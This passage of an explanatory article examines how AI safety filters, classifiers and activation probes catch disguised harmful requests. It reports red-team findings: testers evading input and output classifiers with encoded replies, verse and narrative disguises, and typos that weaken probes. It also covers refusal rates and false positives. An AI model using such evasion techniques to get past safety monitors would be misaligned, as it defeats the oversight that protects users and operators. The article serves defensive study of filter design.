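Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went further still, presenting the results as holding for any filter-based system and any future technology. But in Gluch's own lecture, as Marinov and Fitzgerald recorded it, the main result applies only to filters much weaker than the model and doesn't rule out filters as powerful as the model.

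The theorems also do not explain most of the errors that researchers have measured on dialect, misspelling or implicit hate, because people can read such texts without solving long puzzles. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, annotators judged the English cases clearly better than any filter did, so much of that gap reflects how developers built and trained the filters. Better training could reduce it without contradicting the proofs.

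### Whether judgement can be separated from intelligence

Ball and colleagues argue that guarding a chatbot with a smaller filter, which they describe as separating intelligence from judgement, can't make an AI system safe. A much weaker filter can't recognise everything the model can. If the filter were as capable as the untrusted model, the operator could use it instead, but someone would still have to make sure the filter was safe.

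Ball and colleagues direct this argument at a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own and could check the actions of other systems. They say Bengio's group accepts that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, and they ask why anyone would then use the overseen system.

One answer is that the two systems can have different jobs. A model that only returns a verdict has fewer ways to cause harm than one that writes programs and sends messages, so an operator might trust it as a filter without wanting it as an assistant. Cost is a practical objection, because checking every request would double the bill if it took as much computation as answering. A small filter could refer the most doubtful 2% of requests to the large one, which would add only about 2% to the bill.

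Referring doubtful cases could help with verse, slang or mixed languages, where a small filter may detect that a text is unusual even if it can't interpret it. It wouldn't help with the prompts in the proof, because the small filter would not detect anything unusual in them. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem that cover filters at least as powerful as the model. These versions require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key for the attacker to use, which an honest developer would have no reason to build in.

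A filter can also use more than the prompt. An output filter can block a plainly harmful reply without interpreting the disguised request that produced it. The main theorem also doesn't cover filters that use the model's internal activity, and Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to a model's internals. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that such methods could provide guarantees, since they rely on learned classifiers that can make mistakes.

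A filter can be useful without providing a guarantee if misuse takes more effort because of it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that better detection makes a filter harder to bypass. In the 2024 version, they add that people may never find or exploit the cases that no procedure can decide, so demanding certainty may be too cautious. But they expect that attackers can reliably use re-encoding and combined replies.

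Suppose a filter blocks 95% of attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. Someone would need 20 attempts on average to get one through, which would give the operator 19 blocked attempts from which to detect a pattern. The operator's advantage shrinks if the person can reuse a successful disguise or share it with others. The value of a 95% block rate also depends on the harm. Blocking 95% of insults makes a forum a much better place to talk, but even a single reply with instructions for a dangerous weapon could be unacceptable.

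Amer and colleagues recommend that rules for filters specify an acceptable error rate, the kind of use it applies to and how determined an attacker the filter should withstand. They also warn that blocking more isn't always safer, because a filter may withhold a warning or a remedy that someone needs. Where an operator needs certainty, they suggest controlling actions instead of judging text. A monitor that can inspect and stop each of a program's actions before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions, such as deleting files. This works for programs and for chatbots that use tools, but it doesn't help with a written threat, which does its harm as soon as someone reads it.

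## Defences that use more than the wording of the input

Besides the wording of a request, an operator can use the chatbot's reply, its internal activity, the rest of the conversation and the account's history to help work out what a disguised message is for. These checks take computing power, and some also cause delay, more false positives or a loss of privacy.

### Checking the reply

Suppose the detective-novel forum runs a chatbot that must not reveal the ending, and someone asks for the ending in an elaborate poem. An input filter may miss the request. But if the chatbot understands it and replies "The butler did it", an output filter only has to recognise an ordinary spoiler.

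In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection an output filter adds. Anthropic had paid testers to get forbidden answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its chatbot Claude. The researchers took a random tenth of the testers' prompts and counted how many got a detailed harmful answer under different kinds of protection.

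| Protection | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (a version of the model without safety training) | about 16% |
| The model's own refusals | about 14% |
| Refusals and an input classifier | 2% |
| Refusals, an input classifier and an output classifier | 0.5% |

The first figure is low, probably because many testers changed the meaning of the question while trying to get past the safeguards. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the prompts that the input classifier missed.

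In a separate test, output classifiers did better on replies to unfamiliar disguises than on replies to those from the training data. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. An unfamiliar disguise changes the request, but the reply may look like any other harmful reply. Some of the unfamiliar disguises also made the chatbot's answers worse, which may have made the answers look more suspicious.

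Most chatbots display a reply as they write it, so an output filter has to act before the reply is complete. After every token, Anthropic's classifier estimates whether the whole reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply once the score passes a threshold. The two classifiers together blocked 96.7% of 10,000 replies to disguised requests. In 117 cases (1.17%), the part the user would already have seen was harmful. Holding back each reply until it is complete would prevent this but make every user wait.

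If either filter can block an exchange, adding an output filter cannot reduce false positives and may add more. An operator could instead block an exchange only when both filters flag it. A crime writer whose request looks alarming would then get a harmless murder scene, but a miss by either filter would let harm through. Output filters also do nothing for posts on a social platform, where there is no chatbot reply to check.

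### When the reply is disguised too

A user can also ask the chatbot to disguise its answer. A filter that reads only the reply then lacks the key to the code, which is the problem Glukhov and colleagues describe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers got past Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers this way.

Disguising the exchange tends to make the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a disguise, 49.0% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. Anyone who relied on the disguised answers would get more wrong information. The difference between the two disguises suggests that people may find others that reduce accuracy less.

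Cunningham and colleagues address this with an exchange classifier, which processes the request and then checks the reply alongside it as the reply is generated. A user might tell the forum's chatbot to mention rain if the butler is guilty. "It rained on Tuesday" looks harmless by itself, but a classifier that has access to the request can detect that it reveals the ending. Anthropic's version needed 50% more computing than the separate classifiers because it used a larger model to check the replies.

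This works for chatbots because the user has to explain the code in the conversation. People who write to each other can agree on a code elsewhere, as the forum's members did with "the kettle".

### Classifiers trained from a written policy

Anthropic also trains its classifiers on unusually varied data. It starts with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. One version forbids help with producing chemical weapons, but permits school chemistry, the chemistry of cooking and the safe handling of household chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies on both kinds of topic. Programs and language models then make more versions of these examples by translating, paraphrasing and applying known disguises, sometimes several at once. Another model invents new disguises.

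Because harmful and harmless examples both appear in unusual forms, the classifier is less likely to treat the form itself as a sign of harm. HaloGuard's early version made that mistake with Chinese. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more disguised requests as the number of types of variation grew. They also found that listing the permitted topics was essential for limiting false positives.

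The researchers tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was unusable as a product.

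A later version used smaller models and a longer list of permitted topics. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of disguised requests about chemical weapons, while the unprotected chatbot blocked 14%. But the paid testers had attacked only the prototype, so the best evidence of robustness and the low refusal rate come from different systems. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons, its false positives rose to about 1.74% of traffic.

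### What the 2026 version changed

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The newest one monitors all exchanges with a probe on the chatbot's internal activity, sends about 5.5% of them to a separate exchange classifier, and combines the two scores. In the table, a strategy counts as a serious weakness if it got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

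| System | Computing, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

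The saving in computing is large and clear, but the differences in robustness are based on very few discovered weaknesses. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found about 19 serious weaknesses in the 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems, but they found eight. That is fairly good evidence of an improvement, but too little to rank the three newer systems, since testers would have found about two weaknesses in the newest at the rate of either of the others. The target questions, rewards and protected models also changed between tests.

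The paper compares the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. A fairer comparison is with the 0.073% in the first row, which is the rate for Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design. These rates combine correct and mistaken refusals across all traffic, so they don't show whether speakers of some languages or dialects are refused disproportionately often.

No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the reward programme did find some for the system in the third row, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic itself ran the tests in the table. All of the tests concerned weapons, and a written policy can define forbidden content about weapons much more clearly than it can distinguish an insult from a joke.

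### How a probe monitors a reply

A probe adds little computation because it uses numbers the chatbot has to calculate anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

At each token, Anthropic's probe multiplies the numbers from all the chatbot's layers by learned weights and adds the results to get *z*. During training, it averages *z* over 16 tokens before converting it to a score. If 15 tokens have *z* = −2 and one alarming word has *z* = 8, the average is about −1.4 and the score is 0.20, whereas the alarming word alone would have scored almost 1.

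Each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences. Training the probe to give every token a high score would teach it that those sentences are harmful. The developers therefore weight the error at token *t* by

*w*(*t*) = exp(*z̄*(*t*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z̄*(*s*)/*τ*), summed over all tokens *s*,

where *z̄* is the averaged sum and *τ* controls how strongly the training concentrates on the highest values. With *τ* = 1 and averages of −3, −2 and 4, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight. The probe can then score the harmless opening low without much penalty. In a harmless reply, the same formula makes a confident false alarm very costly.

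On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe stopped nearly as many harmful answers as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Google also uses probes to check requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the harmful requests hidden in very long inputs, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the signal. The design the researchers chose calculates weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of these requests and flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs.

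### Whether probes respond to harm or to style

A probe should help with disguised language because it can use any meaning the chatbot has extracted from the text, but training can still lead it to rely on surface form. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on texts from the same datasets, but accuracy fell to between 0% and 43% on harmful requests from other datasets. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

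The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The probes classified only 8–37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 83–100%, so the probes had largely learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

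These probes were trained on narrow datasets and used only the last token of the request. Anthropic's probe may have done better largely because its training data was more varied, but style still mattered in Google's tests. The table compares Google's chosen probe with two Gemini models instructed to act as filters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of those two models, wrote the narratives by working harmful requests into stories. The conversations become harmful gradually. The harmless texts are about cybersecurity and resemble attacks. All figures are percentages.

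| Filter | Plain requests missed | Narratives missed | Conversations missed | Harmless requests flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen probe | 8.6 | 42.5 | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 20.7 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 33.9 | 20.9 | 6.7 | 13.1 |

All three filters missed narratives most often, and the probe's detection rate fell the most. On harmless coding requests unrelated to attacks, the probe flagged 0.7% and Flash flagged 0.3%.

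Misspellings can also affect a probe even when the chatbot handles them correctly. In *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), researchers at the security company Zenity made an average of 3.3 small typing changes per message, mostly near the end. The share of malicious messages caught by a probe that read only the final position fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The probe's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless messages before the changes. A typo strongly changed the model's activity at that token, but most of the effect disappeared within about ten tokens.

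A probe that averaged the last 16 positions lost only 0.9 percentage points to typos. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activity at that text reduced the loss to 0.6 points. When David and colleagues trained the probe on misspelled text, the loss was 3.7 points. Averaging helped less when the typos were spread throughout the message. Even without typos, AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 on datasets the probe had not been trained on, so typos may not be its largest problem.

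Researchers disagree about how well probes work across languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined 23 languages and concluded that models still represent harmfulness in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. If so, an English-trained probe might need only a new threshold for each language.

Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that such tests were too easy because the harmless requests looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained a probe on English requests and tested it on machine translations, first with ordinary harmless requests and then with contrast cases. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B.

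| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Contrast cases |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A filter with an AUC of 0.561 is not useful at any threshold. A second model gave similar results. Poor translation may explain part of the Amharic result, but AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese, although those translations were about equally good. Each test used only 450 requests, and the paper once describes its harmful contrast cases as safe. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also found only a weak connection between low-resource prompts and a model's English representation of harm, though its evidence is correlational.

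The probe worked best at a much later layer of the model for contrast cases than for ordinary requests. *PGuard* (2026) describes a newer probe-like filter that chooses which layers to use at each token, which might help it adapt to this difference.

### Guard models that reason over a policy

A reasoning guard model writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. It can work through what an indirect request means, compare it with each rule and leave an explanation for a moderator. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models of this kind, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The operator supplies the policy with each text and chooses low, medium or high reasoning effort.

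The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Both models were wrong more often than right, though applying several policies is harder than answering one yes-or-no question. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, TechInformed reports. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends the gpt-oss-safeguard models for subtle harms with few training examples, when good labels matter more than speed.

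Guard models that reason before giving a verdict can be slow. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models for text and images. The reasoning model wrote about 238 tokens and took about 10 seconds per verdict, while the other gave only a label, took 68 milliseconds and was also more accurate on replies. A 10-second wait might be acceptable for reviewing a reported post but not for live chat.

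It is also unclear how much the written reasoning helps. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained guards on the same examples with and without it and found no gain in accuracy. When false positives were held to a strict limit, the label-only guard caught far more harmful content than the reasoning one. Na suggests that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. It might help more with slang, metaphor and mixed languages, and *MrGuard* (2025) reports leading results for a reasoning guard on several multilingual tests, including some with code-switching. Its generated training data covers only languages with a medium or large amount of text, so the results are weak evidence about low-resource ones.

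Newer designs try to keep the benefits of reasoning at a lower cost:

- *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning only for policies it predicts will be hard to apply.
- *LPG* (2026) limits the reasoning to three fixed steps, which identify the intent, check the relevant rules and give the verdict.
- *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) replaces the written reasoning with extra rounds of internal calculation, which saves time but leaves no explanation to read.

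A guard may not apply the policy it is given. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) notes that Llama Guard 4 automatically judges texts by its own list of harms, so testing it on the policy of the social network Bluesky required an override. Another guard in the study had to answer ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm, which adds to the cost.

### The conversation and the account

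Some harm becomes visible only over several messages, as Kaushik and Hasan found on Roblox. A filter that reads the whole conversation can connect a question about someone's age with a later suggestion to meet. But Google's results show that reading more context isn't enough. All three filters missed more of the gradual conversations than of the plain requests, and also flagged more of the harmless conversations. Experts and language models wrote these conversations for the test, so the rates may differ for real ones.

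Reading the context also takes more computing. In 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled from Claude's website, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600. A filter that reads both would process over 30 times as much text as one that reads only replies, although it can avoid some of this work by storing earlier calculations.

Account history can reveal someone who tries one disguise after another. Cunningham and colleagues identified genuine testers this way, counting attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused. Suppose a filter flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's messages and 5% of the messages from someone testing disguises. An operator that reviewed every account with at least three flags in 100 messages would review about 88% of the people testing disguises and only about 1 in 50,000 ordinary users.

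That calculation assumes that false positives are spread randomly across ordinary users. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of messages in a dialect, about a third of the people who write in it will also reach three flags. An account rule can therefore turn a small bias in the filter into repeated investigations of the same people. The operator should check the flagged messages before punishing anyone and compare how often the rule selects speakers of different languages and dialects.

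An output classifier or probe can discard the text after scoring it, but using account history requires keeping a record. Storing only the number of flags exposes less, though a reviewer then can't check whether the flags were right. Storing the messages allows an appeal but creates a collection of sensitive conversations, which employees could misuse or a government could demand. The risk is greatest for people who use coded language for their own safety. On services where only the participants can decrypt messages, the operator can't read the conversation unless the filter runs on a participant's device or someone reports it.

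Developers can reduce some of these risks. Kramár and colleagues removed personal details from the user traffic in their tests, and Sharma and colleagues collected harmless training examples from contractors instead of using customers' conversations. An operator can also delete records after a fixed period and give reviewers only the messages they need. These limits are easier to justify for a forum that hides spoilers than for a service that tries to detect grooming, because a few isolated messages may not be enough to detect it.

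### A cheap filter before a costly one

Since nearly all exchanges are harmless, an operator can use a cascade, in which one filter that needs little compute checks every exchange and a second that needs more checks only those the first flags. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. The first filter uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and flags 98% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, so it passes on 980 + 49,950 = 50,930. The second filter uses 100 units per exchange and makes the final decision.

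| | Costly filter on everything | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges blocked | 950 | 935 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 50 | 65 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | 999 | 600 |
| Cost in units | 100,000,000 | 6,093,000 |

The cascade uses about 6% as much computing time as running the second filter on every exchange. It blocks fewer harmless exchanges because both filters have to flag an exchange before it is blocked. It also misses 15 more harmful ones, which the second filter would have caught if the first had passed them on. The operator should therefore set the first filter's threshold low, since a false positive at that stage uses computing time but doesn't block a user. Only about 5% of exchanges have to wait for the second filter.

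Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, so the probe decided clear cases, whether harmful or harmless, and sent only uncertain ones to a Gemini model. One such cascade had a slightly lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Because the probe can block some exchanges by itself, the Gemini model never checks its confident false positives.

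### Reviewers who speak the language

People can be the last stage of a cascade. A reviewer who speaks the language may recognise a joke, a local fraud or a reclaimed word that every filter misclassifies. Reviewers need the right background as well as time, since annotators judge a message differently when they know which dialect it is in. An operator could send messages in a dialect to people who use it and compare their decisions with those of other reviewers.

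Human review is too slow and expensive for most decisions. If each of the 1,535 exchanges blocked per million in the example took one minute to review, the work would take about 26 hours. At the same rate, a service with Roblox's 6 billion messages a day would have 9.2 million cases to review daily and need about 19,000 people working eight hours each. Operators therefore have to reserve human review for appeals, serious harms and doubtful cases.

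Reviewing only what the filters flag would also hide their misses, such as the implicit hate in romanised Hindi that the Qwen3Guard models failed to flag. Checking a random sample of passed messages would find few misses, because if 0.1% of messages are harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one at most. Reports from users who speak the language would find more for the same effort, though people can also use reports to harass others.

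### Why two layers can share a blind spot

When either of two filters can block a message, harm gets through only if both miss it. If each misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect them to miss 1% together. That is correct only if a miss by one filter makes a miss by the other no more likely. In general,

*P*(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *c*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *c* is the covariance, which is positive when the filters tend to miss the same messages.

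Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 harmful messages are in ordinary prose and 1,000 are in verse. The two filters each miss 2% of the prose and 82% of the verse, and their errors are independent within each form.

| Form | Harmful messages | Missed by each filter | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 9,000 | 180 | about 4 |
| Verse | 1,000 | 820 | about 672 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | about 676 |

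Each filter misses 10% overall, and together they miss nearly 7%. They would miss only 1% together if their misses were independent. If people notice that verse works and all switch to it, the two filters together will miss 67%.

If a cascade blocks a message only when both filters flag it, a harmful message gets through whenever either filter misses it. The cascade therefore lets less harm through when its filters miss the same messages than when they miss different ones, but it still can't catch anything that the better filter would miss.

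Filters are likely to share blind spots if they learned from the same translated examples, the same annotators' mistakes or similar language models. Using different kinds of evidence can reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on disguised requests, their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, although all three had learned from similar examples. A weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores stopped more harmful answers than either alone. The researchers chose the best weighting on the test data, which may exaggerate the gain, but equal weights did almost as well.

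A probe and a separate model can still share a weakness, as Google's results on narratives suggest. Those results include each filter's miss rate but not how often the filters missed the same requests. To measure that overlap, an operator has to run all the defences on the same harmful messages and count those they all miss, separately for each language and style.
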